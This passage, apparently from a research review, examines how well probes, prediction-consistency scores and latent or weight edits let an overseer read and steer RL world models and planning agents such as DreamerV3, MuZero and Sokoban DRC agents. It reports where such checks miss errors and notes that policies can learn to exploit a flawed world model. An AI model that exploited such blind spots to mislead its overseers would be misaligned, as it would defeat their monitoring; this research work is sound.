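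Other variables need a nonlinear probe, including the layout of the small maze and the position of the ball in DIAMOND's later layers. A linear probe recovers most of the T-shaped block's angle, but a nonlinear probe does noticeably better. Results from nonlinear probes need stricter controls. The untrained RSSM provided one for the maze, but Zhang doesn't report how well a nonlinear probe does on raw pixels, so the score of 0.91 for DIAMOND's ball has no baseline.

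Even a nonlinear probe found little or nothing about most walls of the large maze, the angle of the robot's hand or the rotation of the cube. A decoded picture can hide the fact that such information is missing, as in the lamp example. When Maes and colleagues decoded LeWorldModel's predictions for the robot arm, the pictures preserved the overall scene and the cube's movement but not the angle of the hand.

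It is unclear how far these results apply to DreamerV3, because Memory Maze used DreamerV2's world model and the other studies probed different architectures. Probes can also recover positions and velocities from DreamerV3, but it is doubtful whether they can recover small objects. Yao and colleagues ran a ball detector on Breakout frames predicted by DIAMOND and DreamerV3, using 1,992 frames from each. The detector found the ball in 86% of DIAMOND's frames and in none of DreamerV3's.

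## Can a world model encode the state correctly and still predict wrongly?

A probe trained on encoded states tests only the encoder, not the world model's predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested the two separately, on tasks simple enough that the true state and its laws of motion are known exactly.

### Two conditions for a faithful model

They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Let s be the true state of the environment, and f(s, a) the state that really follows after action a. Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s, and f̂ the learned world model. The first condition is

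f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and every action a

The first condition is that predicting from the encoded state gives the same latent state as carrying out the action and encoding the result. The second is that r never gives two different states the same latent state. A model that ignored the lamp in the earlier example could meet the first condition but would fail the second.

LRC measures how closely a model meets the first condition. For unrolls of H steps, the formula is

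LRC(H) = 1 − Σ ‖z_H − ẑ_H‖² / Σ ‖z_H − z̄_H‖²

Both sums run over the test episodes. z_H is the state encoded from what actually happened, ẑ_H is the unrolled state for the same moment, and z̄_H is the average encoded state at that step. Like R², the score is 0 when the predictions are no better than guessing the average. An LRC of 30% still leaves a typical error of about 84% of the states' normal spread. DreamerV3 samples its imagined states at random, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider averaged 500 rollouts from each starting point before computing its score.

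A collapsed model can also have a high LRC, because its latent states are easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also trained probes to check how much of the true state the latent states contain.

LRC compares the two vectors number by number, so it is a poor fit for standard MuZero. De Vries and colleagues found that MuZero's unrolled states lie in a different region from its encoded ones, so MuZero would probably score badly even when its outputs are right. LRC suits the three models in this study better, because DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel are all trained to make their predictions match encoded states.

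### Perfect probes with corrupted predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider first built a case with no learned model. The task is a version of CartPole in which a cart must swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. At each decision, the controller tries 50 random action sequences in a copy of the true simulator and carries out the first action of the best one. The latent state is the true state. They then added random noise to the copy's predictions, in 15 steps from none up to half of each variable's typical scale.

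A probe reads the state perfectly at every noise level, while LRC at 30 steps and reward both fall as the noise increases. The probe's score is perfect by construction because the noise is never applied to the encoding, so a probe of encoded states cannot detect these prediction errors. A nonlinear probe still scores perfectly when the state is also scrambled with a fixed, reversible network. A linear probe does poorly on the scrambled state even without noise, so its score does not indicate whether the predictions are accurate either.

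A third version kept the predictions exact and added the noise to the encoder. LRC collapsed, but the probe scores stayed high and the reward could too. A small error in the starting state grows over 30 steps, but the controller replans from a new observation each time, which is probably why it didn't need accurate predictions that far ahead. A low LRC can therefore come from the encoder as well as the dynamics, and it doesn't always mean that the agent will fail.

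### High reward with poor predictions

The main experiment used three tasks: CartPole, Pendulum (swinging up a pendulum with a weak motor) and Reacher (moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target). Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each model with four random seeds per task, once from images and once from the true state, including velocities. In most conditions, the error of nonlinear probes was 0 to 7% of a shuffled control's for positions and 3 to 22% for velocities, so by the usual standard of probing, the models encoded the states well.

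The unrolled states were often much worse. The table gives the CartPole results, with LRC at 10 steps and a maximum reward of 1,000. The rewards for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 from images come from *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group.

| Model | Input | LRC, 10 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 871 |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8% | 899 |
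| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | Images | 29.6% | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel | Images | 96.7% | 151 |

TD-MPC2 controls the pole about equally well from images and from the true state, but when it uses images, its unrolled states are only slightly more accurate than guessing the average.

A poor world model may do little harm to these agents' performance because they make limited use of its predictions when acting. In its standard settings, TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead and relies on its value network beyond that, while DreamerV3 doesn't unroll its model at all when it acts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may also hold predictive information that makes up for a poor world model. They cite Letcher and colleagues, who extracted a model from an agent's values, but that work relied mostly on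 agents with several goals, whereas the agents here have one task each.

The test data also favour LeWorldModel. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider computed LRC on episodes of random actions, with bursts of high energy to cover many situations. Half of LeWorldModel's training data came from the same random process. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own play, which includes fewer wild swings once they have mastered the task. Unfamiliar data can't fully explain their low scores from images, because the versions trained on true states also learned from their own play and scored above 95%. Still, the low scores don't measure how well these models predict the consequences of what the agent normally does.

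In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether TD-MPC2 predicts better than a "memoriser" that retrieves the most similar recorded situation. They trained TD-MPC2 on Pendulum, with scrambled state variables as input, and scored both systems' rollouts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is as bad as predicting no movement.

At 10 steps the standard TD-MPC2 scored 0.58 and the memoriser 0.28, and TD-MPC2 was significantly better in six of the seven settings tested. At 5 steps it was significantly better in only two, presumably because a similar past situation still predicts well over so short a time. At 25 steps the standard model scored −0.01, no better than predicting no movement. The measure allows for timing errors, so even the good score at 10 steps shows that the predicted path had the right shape, but not necessarily the right speed.

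Francisco and colleagues also changed the encoded state and checked whether the predictions changed as the real pendulum's motion would. They scaled the error so that a model predicting no response to the change would score 1. The standard model scored 1.00 at 5 steps, 1.61 at 10 and 2.09 at 25. These figures depend on a linear map from latent states to observations, which could miss dynamics that the model encodes nonlinearly. Still, a model can follow recorded trajectories reasonably well without usefully predicting what would happen if the pendulum were moving faster.

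### Good predictions with low reward

LeWorldModel shows the reverse pattern on CartPole, with an LRC of about 97% at ten steps and a reward of 151. Ten steps may be too few to judge by, because swinging up the pole takes coordinated action over more than 30, but a version given the true velocities still had an LRC of 94.4% at 30 steps and a reward of only 195. From the true state, LeWorldModel reached 99.9% at 30 steps and a reward of 757. If prediction accuracy explains this difference in reward, the task needs very accurate predictions, and an overseer could easily mistake the shortfall for a rounding difference.

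The planner could also be at fault, as Singh found for distant goals in TwoRoom. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang show that such planners can make a model look worse than it is, because they score only the end of a plan while the agent carries out only the beginning before replanning. That explanation fits the CartPole result less well, because Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider decoded the true state from every predicted step, added up the distances to the goal over the whole plan, and reported the best of several planners. But a planner searches for plans that seem good, so it can pick the few action sequences for which the model predicts a better outcome than would really occur. Those errors have little effect on the average error over recorded actions.

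In a stronger example from the follow-up, Schmidt and colleagues trained new world models to predict many steps at a time. The models' LRC one second ahead averaged 96% to 98% over the three tasks, compared with 52% for DreamerV3 and 16% for TD-MPC2. The new models learned to control Pendulum and Reacher, but scored at most 232 on CartPole from images.

Schmidt and colleagues also found that LRC can rise without the latent state becoming more complete. In one version on CartPole, extending training from 1 step to 20 raised LRC from 0% to 86%, but the share of the true state's variance that a nonlinear probe could recover stayed at about 38%. The model had become much better at predicting its latent state, which still left out most of what was happening. As a further check, they used the model's prediction to pick out the true future state from among 512 wrong ones, which worked 28% of the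 time.

### Missing speeds and scrambled inputs

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider looked for the cause of the gap between images and true states. One possible cause was velocity, which a single image does not show. They trained new CartPole models that received the true velocities of the cart and pole with each image. During a rollout, the models no longer received the velocities and had to carry them forward themselves. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained versions of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel that saw one frame at a time instead of three. The table gives velocity errors as percentages of a shuffled control's error.

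| Model | LRC, 10 steps | LRC with velocities | Velocity error | Velocity error with velocities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 63.8% | 37.9% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2, three frames | 29.6% | 80.8% | 11.5% | 1.9% |
| TD-MPC2, one frame | 27.7% | 79.5% | 130.6% | 1.8% |
| LeWorldModel, three frames | 96.7% | 99.6% | 10.2% | 1.3% |
| LeWorldModel, one frame | 79.4% | 99.3% | 130.4% | 1.3% |

When TD-MPC2's velocity error was cut from 11.5% to 1.9%, its LRC rose by 51 points. Even a probe error of 11.5% can matter, because small errors in speed add up at every step, and the prediction errors were largest where the cart and pole moved fastest. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific explanation, that world models tend to continue a motion without modelling the forces that change it. Better starting velocities would help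 such a model only for a while. With one frame and the true velocities, TD-MPC2's LRC fell from 79.5% at 10 steps to 5.0% at 30, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The agent still earned a reward of 865.

Adding velocities to the input didn't help DreamerV3. At 10 steps its LRC fell by 26 points, and its reward fell too, although the paper describes the velocities as having no effect on it. Its velocity error hardly changed, so the model seems to have made little use of the extra input. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest a mismatch between the posterior, which receives the velocities, and the prior, which has to predict without them.

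A model can have a high LRC even when its latent state is incomplete. LeWorldModel with one frame had an LRC of 79%, although its latent state contained no recoverable velocity. The model can still predict much of the rest of the state.

The other possible cause was the form of the input. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with the five numbers of the CartPole state, passed through one, two or three layers of a fixed scrambling network. The scrambling is reversible, so no information is lost. LeWorldModel's LRC and reward still fell as the number of layers grew, and it solved the task only with one layer or none.

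This is hard to see from the probe scores. With one layer, the position error was about 0.5% of the control's, and the controller succeeded. With two layers, the error was just over 1.5%, and the controller failed. It also failed with image inputs, where the error was slightly above 1%. An overseer who saw any of these errors alone would call the encoding excellent. The velocity error also rose with the second layer, which may partly explain the failure.

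### Training a new agent inside a frozen model

LRC tests a model on recorded actions. Lu and colleagues used a harder test. They trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside a frozen world model, then had it play the real game. If the model is a good simulator, the new policy should play about as well as the agent the model came from. They tested DreamerV3, DIAMOND and three models built on sequence networks. Two of these, TWISTER and STORM, predict latent states, and the third, Simulus, predicts image tokens much as IRIS does.

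The scores are for Pong, where −21 means losing every point.

| World model | Original agent | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The policies from DreamerV3's frozen models did worse than the original agents in 23 of 26 Atari games, tied in two, and did better in one, Krull. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, they scored 419, compared with the original agent's 2,954. The ties are uninformative because the original agent had learned almost nothing in either game. STORM's policies did worse in all 26 games. Each figure comes from a single training run, so results for individual games may be unreliable, but the overall pattern is too consistent to be chance.

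Lu and colleagues also watched what the frozen models generated while an independently trained policy played Pong inside them. All five models made visible mistakes. Objects vanished, as described earlier, and the ball moved wrongly or interacted with the paddle in impossible ways, so a policy that practises in such a game can't learn when to hit the ball.

A policy can also learn to profit from the mistakes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

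J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

where J is the expected total reward. The paper proves that, once the set of possible policies is large enough, such a pair exists for practically every imperfect model. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as reality does and cases where every policy is worth the same. The theorem doesn't say how much reward the wrong choice costs, or that training will find it, so it makes Lu and colleagues' result less surprising without explaining its size.

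Dreamer's architecture may add its own bias. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained RSSMs on four simulated control tasks and started rollouts from unfamiliar situations. The unrolled states drifted back towards familiar regions of latent space, although the same actions led somewhere else in the real environment. When the familiar regions came from successful play, the model predicted too much reward. The evidence for the drift is mainly two-dimensional plots, which Berger and colleagues present as observations rather than definitive findings. If the drift is common, an overseer would find wrong rollouts hard to spot, because they would decode into ordinary-looking scenes.

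### Making the model attend to the ball

Since many of the mistakes in Pong involved the ball, Lu and colleagues added a loss for the ball alone:

ball loss = Σ mₚ · (xₚ − x̂ₚ)² / Σ mₚ

Here xₚ is a value in the real image, x̂ₚ is the model's version of it, and mₚ is 1 inside the ball and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the size of the region makes a small object count as much as a large one. If the ball covers 4 of 4,096 pixels and the new loss has a weight of 0.1, an error in a ball pixel counts about 100 times as much as an error elsewhere. In this method, called concept-guided spatial regularization, someone has to choose the important object in advance. Lu and colleagues prompted an image-segmentation model on a few frames, and it then marked the ball in the rest.

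The five world models were retrained on the same recorded games, and new policies were trained with only the generated images as input. With the best weight for each model, the score in the real Pong game rose from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3, from −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND, from −20.3 to −8.3 for TWISTER and from −16.8 to −5.1 for Simulus. STORM stayed at −21.0. The rollouts of DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER also looked better.

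These gains are real, but they depend on the choice of weight. The best weight differed between models and between sets of recorded games, and Lu and colleagues picked it using the same scores they report. A weight of 1.0 worked best for TWISTER but lowered DIAMOND's score to −20.8. The improved policies still lost on average, so these models have problems beyond drawing the ball badly.

### Does the model only need to be right near the agent's own behaviour?

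A world model can be useful in training without being a complete simulator. The agent keeps playing the real game, and training on the new data corrects the model in the situations the agent currently reaches. On this view, a policy trained from scratch is an unfair test of the model, because it reaches situations that the final agent stopped visiting long ago.

Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the world model partway through ordinary training while the agent kept playing, collecting data and improving its policy. If constant correction matters, freezing should hurt, and freezing earlier should hurt more. All runs lasted 1.5 times the normal training length, and the rows show when the model was frozen, as a share of the normal length.

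| Model frozen | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| At 50% | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| At 75% | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At 100% | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

DreamerV3's results fit the first half of the prediction. Even when its world model was frozen after normal training, further practice in that model ruined the policy. DIAMOND and TWISTER lost less performance, but freezing DIAMOND's model latest did the most damage, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Simulus did no worse with a frozen model. Lu and colleagues conclude that continual updating only partly explains the agents' success.

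STORM is perhaps the best evidence for the reply. A new policy trained in its frozen model could not win a single point, yet an agent that could already play kept a score of 20.0 while training in a model frozen at the end of normal training. We would expect this if the model were accurate for the agent's usual behaviour and poor elsewhere.

This may be good enough for an agent's designer, but it is less useful to an overseer who wants to know what would happen if the agent did something else. MuZero's values have the same problem for rarely taken actions.

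### Is full faithfulness too much to ask?

The conditions for a faithful model are stricter than most tasks require, since a value-equivalent model can distort details that don't matter to its task and still work well for that task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose the stricter standard so that the same model could serve any task in the environment.

The objection applies clearly to the second condition, since a lamp that affects nothing need not appear in the latent state. It applies less to a low LRC. A model that leaves the lamp out of both the encoded and the unrolled state doesn't lower its score by doing so. The score drops only if the model encodes the lamp and then predicts it badly, because LRC weights each number in the vector by how much it varies, regardless of its importance for the task. Some of DreamerV3's error from images could come from such irrelevant details, as its latent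 states hold enough detail to redraw the screen. CartPole has few of them, though, since a controller needs the cart's position, the pole's angle and both velocities to swing the pole up and balance it.

An overseer who cares about one variable can avoid the problem by decoding that variable from the unrolled states and comparing it with its true value. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did this for a few CartPole episodes. When the inputs were images, the angles predicted by all three models diverged from the true angles within 30 steps.

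## Can an agent's memory or plan be changed by editing its latent state?

Editing an agent can mean changing its latent state while it runs or changing the weights of its network. Suppose an agent has seen a key behind the left-hand door and is going back to get it. A latent edit would overwrite that one memory, so the agent would try the right-hand door this time and form memories normally in the next episode. A weight edit would change how the network stores or uses memories in every later episode. Latent edits are easier to undo, since the overseer can stop applying them or restart the episode. Weight edits don't need anyone present while the agent runs, but their side effects last until someone restores the old weights.

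No published study appears to have steered MuZero's or Dreamer's actions towards a chosen outcome by editing a latent state, although researchers have changed DreamerV3's behaviour by editing its weights. We know about latent edits from the two architectures, from edits to imagined futures and from experiments on other recurrent agents.

### Editing DreamerV3's weights

Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, found that a DreamerV3 agent's memory representations are sparse, meaning that a small part of the latent state carries what the agent remembers. They then extracted circuits, small subnetworks that are enough to produce a behaviour. Some circuits kept full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters.

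Their extraction method is differentiable, so gradient descent can search for the circuit. Methods of this kind usually multiply each weight by a mask mᵢ between 0 and 1, keep the weights themselves fixed, and train only the masks:

loss = (error on the task) + λ · Σ mᵢ

The second term pushes every mask towards 0, and λ sets how strongly. A mask stays near 1 only if removing its weight would raise the error by more than it would lower the penalty. Researchers then round the masks to 0 or 1, which leaves a circuit they can run by itself.

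If a circuit performs as well as the whole agent, its weights are sufficient for the task. The whole agent may also use other weights, because training a mask is itself a form of learning. Sobotka and colleagues found that applying their circuits as masks improved undertrained versions of the agent. They also found that the circuits emerge early in training, so the masks may work by removing weights that interfere with a circuit already in place. But some of the improvement may come from the search that produced the masks, because it looked for good performance.

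Finally, Sobotka and colleagues used the circuits to edit the model with gradients and changed the agent's behaviour with an average success rate of 90%. In the abstract, they don't name the task, define a successful edit or report any measure of side effects, so an overseer can't judge from the 90% how much control the edits provide. An edit could count as a success because the agent turned right where it used to turn left, even if it then failed the rest of the task. An overseer would also need to know whether the agent still remembers things the edit wasn't meant to change, and whether the new behaviour holds in situations that weren't used in the editing.

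The result is still the most direct evidence that someone can change a trained Dreamer agent's behaviour through its memory components, but it does not show that changing the latent state during a run would also work.

### A latent edit to MuZero lasts for one search

MuZero computes a new root state s⁰ from recent observations before every move and carries no latent state over from the previous move. An edit to s⁰, or to any other node in the tree, should therefore last for only one search. To keep the edit in force, an overseer would have to repeat it at every move.

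The effects of an edit can outlast the edit itself, since the agent can't take back a move in a real game. If the agent is still training, its policy also learns to match the visit counts from the edited search, so a temporary edit could permanently change the weights. These are inferences from how MuZero works, and nobody seems to have tested them.

To change the move, a latent edit has to change the scores that guide the search. Suppose two actions have had 10 visits each. The first has a prior of 0.7 and a value of 0.5, and the second has a prior of 0.3 and a value of 0.4. With c = 1.25, the search scores them as

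first action: 0.5 + 1.25 · 0.7 · √20 / 11 ≈ 0.86

second action: 0.4 + 1.25 · 0.3 · √20 / 11 ≈ 0.55

An edit has to raise the second action's value from 0.4 to about 0.70 for the search to prefer that action at this step. Raising its prior from 0.3 to about 0.60, and lowering the other prior to match, would have the same immediate effect.

Winning one step is not enough, because MuZero chooses its move from the visit counts at the end of the search. The table continues the example by giving the approximate number of visits to the second action, assuming that the values and priors stay fixed after the edit.

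| Edit to the second action | After 50 simulations | After 800 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80 |
| Value raised to 0.71 | 30 | 690 |
| Prior raised to 0.60 | 23 | 175 |

The prior's influence fades as visits accumulate, so if an edit changes only the prior, the action with the higher value eventually gets more visits anyway. Editing the value has more effect the longer the search runs. But with the 50 simulations MuZero runs on Atari, even the value edit would give the second action only 60% of the visits.

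Editing a single node hardly changes that value, because it is an average over earlier simulations. If all ten simulations of the second action had returned 0.4, raising one of them to the maximum of 1 would lift the average only to 0.46, and it would take six such changes to pass 0.70. Editing the first state in the branch before the search has expanded it should work better, because the dynamics function computes all later states in the branch from that state.

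*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same features of the search as a protection against errors. In some environments with random outcomes, MuZero's value network gave correct values for the first action in a simulated line but could give misleading ones for later states. MuZero still performed surprisingly well because its prior made the search less likely to open the misleading branches, and because averaging over all the nodes meant that the correct first value lost its influence only after many simulations. The prior and the averaging would also limit the effect of an overseer's edit deep in the tree. Guei and colleagues likewise found strong play despite invalid states in the search tree, so altering one node may not change the move.

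An overseer who only wants to prevent a move could mask it at the root, as MuZero already does with illegal moves, or change its prior or value directly in the search tree. Either would be simpler than working out which latent state would produce the desired prior or value. Editing the latent state would be useful mainly for changing what the agent predicts about its situation, such as the position of an opponent's piece, and then letting the search find a response.

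### In Dreamer, an edit can enter the memory

An edit to zₜ, the sampled part of Dreamer's latent state, affects the current action. It also affects the next memory, hₜ₊₁, before the next observation replaces zₜ. An edit to the memory hₜ goes into hₜ₊₁ directly.

How long the edit survives there depends on how fast the network overwrites its memory. The memory network of an RSSM is typically a gated recurrent unit (GRU) or a similar design, as Oh explains, and *ARROW* (2026), which builds on DreamerV3, uses a standard GRU. For each number in the memory, a GRU computes

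new memory = (1 − u) · old memory + u · proposed memory

where u, between 0 and 1, is a gate that the network sets at every step. If u stays constant and the edit doesn't affect the proposed memory, a fraction (1 − u)ᵏ of the edit remains after k steps. With u = 0.02, 36% is left after 50 steps. With u = 0.5, only 3% is left after five.

The real calculation is less predictable because the gate and the proposed memory both depend on the old memory, and the network can amplify an edit as well as erase it. New observations can also contradict an edit. The next image will do so if the edit moves a visible object, but an edit to the position of an object the agent saw earlier and can no longer see won't be contradicted until the agent goes back to look. The remembered objects in the maze experiments by Pasukonis and colleagues would therefore be better targets than the ball in Breakout.

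Yao and colleagues measured how long one kind of edit lasts in DreamerV3, though only in imagined futures. They showed the model 64 real frames, let it predict four more unaided, and then made a single edit to the probabilities from which it samples zₜ, leaving hₜ unchanged. The model then predicted further frames unaided. The table below gives results for the correction described earlier, which copies in what the model would have computed from the real frame. It shows the improvement over an unedited rollout, in percentage points of each task's accuracy score.

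| Task | Edited frame | Average over the next eight | Eighth frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

In Crafter, the benefit fell steadily. In the other two tasks, it grew slightly after the edit and then held steady, so the effect of a one-time change to the sample can last at least eight steps.

Yao and colleagues tested where the effect was stored by restoring one part of the latent state to its unedited value one step after the edit and following the rollout for 24 steps. Most of the later effect survived when they restored the sampled part, but the effect disappeared when they restored the memory. This matches the architecture. The result is also somewhat relevant to a running agent, because a new observation replaces the sampled part and leaves the memory in place. But a running agent keeps receiving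 observations, which can correct the memory, and these rollouts received none.

Yao and colleagues also trained editors to estimate the right answer when it isn't available to copy in. The most successful one on DreamerV3 used LoReFT, which learns a few directions in latent space and how far to move along each. On Cartpole, it improved the next eight frames by 3.22 points on average, compared with 0.24 for random edits of the same size. In the longer rollouts, the gain was still 4.56 points between steps 17 and 24.

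One of the control tests suggests that this result does not show lasting control. When Yao and colleagues asked the same editor to leave the predicted picture unchanged, the gain was again 3.22 points. The editor seems to have learned a general correction for this model's errors on Cartpole and applied it regardless of the request. To tell the model something specific, such as that the pole is leaning left, an overseer would need an edit that depends on the request.

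The trained editors also generalised poorly. Across all three world models, 68 of 90 combinations of editor, model and task did worse on new episodes or levels than on the ones used to select them, and 25 went from helping to harming. More training data might help, but an overseer could not assume that an edit tested on a few episodes would be safe in the next one.

### Edits that carry out a specific request

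A small recurrent world model offers better evidence for specific edits. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a model with a 192-number latent state on two discs that move and collide in a flat arena. They wanted to change the velocity of one disc in the latent state and have the model continue the new motion on its own. Their edit was

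z* = z + U · c

where z is the original latent state, U contains four directions in latent space, and c gives the distance to move along each. They found the directions by comparing the model's latent states with and without a real change of velocity. A simple formula then computed c from the discs' true positions and velocities and the requested change.

After one edit, the model predicted the next 12 steps without observations or further correction, and its predictions followed the simulator's trajectory for the new velocity. The procedure met its preset standard of working in at least two of three newly trained models. The same four directions also worked for changes to both the horizontal and vertical velocity of a disc, although Liu and Chen had fitted the formula only to changes in one of these velocities.

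Edits to position failed the specificity controls, which compare an edit with alternatives such as random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. This is discouraging for an overseer, because position is usually the easiest variable to read. The model's training also included trajectories with sudden changes of velocity, which may have made its latent states easier to edit in this way. The effect of an edit soon spread from the four directions to the rest of the latent state, so subtracting the original change later would not be enough to reverse it.

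These experiments did not involve an agent. The closest evidence on how a memory edit affects actions comes from recurrent policies without Dreamer's world model. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that an agent's behaviour typically took about 250 steps to settle in ordinary episodes, but about 50 when researchers started it with the memory it would normally reach only after exploring. When they scrambled only the few directions in that memory that their analysis had marked as most important, settling again took about 250 steps.

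So a single edit at the start of an episode can give a recurrent agent useful knowledge it has not yet acquired, or take that knowledge away. However, the transplant copied a complete memory from a successful run, which is easier than working out how to write a particular fact into the memory.

### Redirecting a plan in Sokoban

The strongest evidence that an edit can change a plan comes from agents with no separate world model. They play Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Their recurrent network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move.

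Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in this memory. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" also a possible answer. The correct answers came from what happened in the rest of the episode. A probe that used only the 32 numbers for one square did far better than the same kind of probe on the visible board.

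The probes' outputs across the whole board together trace routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandons one that is blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate with each update.

To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers took the probe's weight vector for an answer, such as "left" or "never", and added it to the agent's memory of a chosen square. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the square where the long route begins. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test edits to the agent's own route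 and 200 to test edits to a box's route, and compared the probe vectors with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it, but their success varied greatly from one vector to the next. The probe vectors did much better and were more consistent, though the gap was smaller for the box's route at the first layer.

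Bush and colleagues specified only which squares to avoid and where to start, and the agent planned the rest of the route. In their examples, the probes decoded a complete new route a few moves after the edit. An edit counted as successful only if the agent took the long route and then solved the puzzle, so the criterion also covers one important side effect, failing the puzzle.

However, Bush and colleagues added the "never" vectors at every step, and kept adding the direction vector until the agent or box had passed the square. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long a plan would stay changed if the edits stopped. The levels were also specially made, with an obvious alternative route for the agent.

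### From probes to single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, analyzed another DRC agent to find which parts of its memory hold the plan. The memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square. The researchers inspected the channels one at a time and identified 59 as path channels, which represent the planned movements of boxes or of the agent. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent plans to push a box to the right from that square.

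Some of these channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the plan for the second box until the first box has passed, and then the plan moves to a short-term channel. An overseer who edited only the short-term channel could change the next push and leave the later plan intact.

To test how much the agent depends on older memory in the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the channels' contents with what the network would compute from the previous observation alone. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels replaced doesn't fully explain the difference.

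They also edited channels to change the agent's next action, over 10,000 moves. Edits to the channels for box movements succeeded 86.3% of the time, slightly more than edits with probe vectors, at 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. These were lower partly because the test included moves where the agent was pushing a box, and the channels for its own movements don't matter in those moves.

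The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from channels that collect the next action just before the output. Editing these channels is almost the same as replacing the action, which an overseer could do without any knowledge of the network. The edits to box movements are therefore better evidence about plans, but this test measured only the next action, whereas Bush and colleagues checked whole episodes.

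In the same study, Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the network's weights, with effects that a change to the latent state can't produce. In the original network, the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other, so only one of two equally good routes stays active. When they set the connecting weights to zero, both routes stayed active. This edit changed how the agent chooses between plans rather than which plan it held. In another test, they adjusted the weights that extend a plan from square to square, and the agent could then solve some larger levels it had previously failed.

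Such clear results may be unusual. The blog post *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes using probes to find representations of intermediate goals in a 5-million-parameter transformer that plays Craftax. The author tried to redirect the agent through these representations, with little success, and concludes that it has goal-dependent reflexes that can be at least partly redirected, but no long-range reasoning of that kind. An overseer can edit a plan only if the agent has one in its memory, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan, though they found signs of planning in a DRC agent on a small Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban agent with a different type of network.

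### Would similar edits work on MuZero or Dreamer?

Like the Sokoban agents, Dreamer has a recurrent memory that feeds into its choice of action, and the method of editing along a probe's direction can also be applied to it. But Dreamer's hₜ is a single vector, without the DRC's separate place for each square of the board. The maze probes described earlier needed the agent's true position and direction to place a wall on the map, and an overseer would need the same information to work out how to move that wall in the agent's memory.

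There is also no evidence that Dreamer's memory contains a plan. The DRC updates its memory several times before each move and plays a game in which short-sighted moves can lead to failure. Standard Dreamer updates its memory once per observation, and its actor learned during training which actions tend to lead to reward. The actor may simply respond to the current latent state. If so, an edit could change what Dreamer's memory records about its surroundings, and therefore its actions, but there would be no planned route to rewrite.

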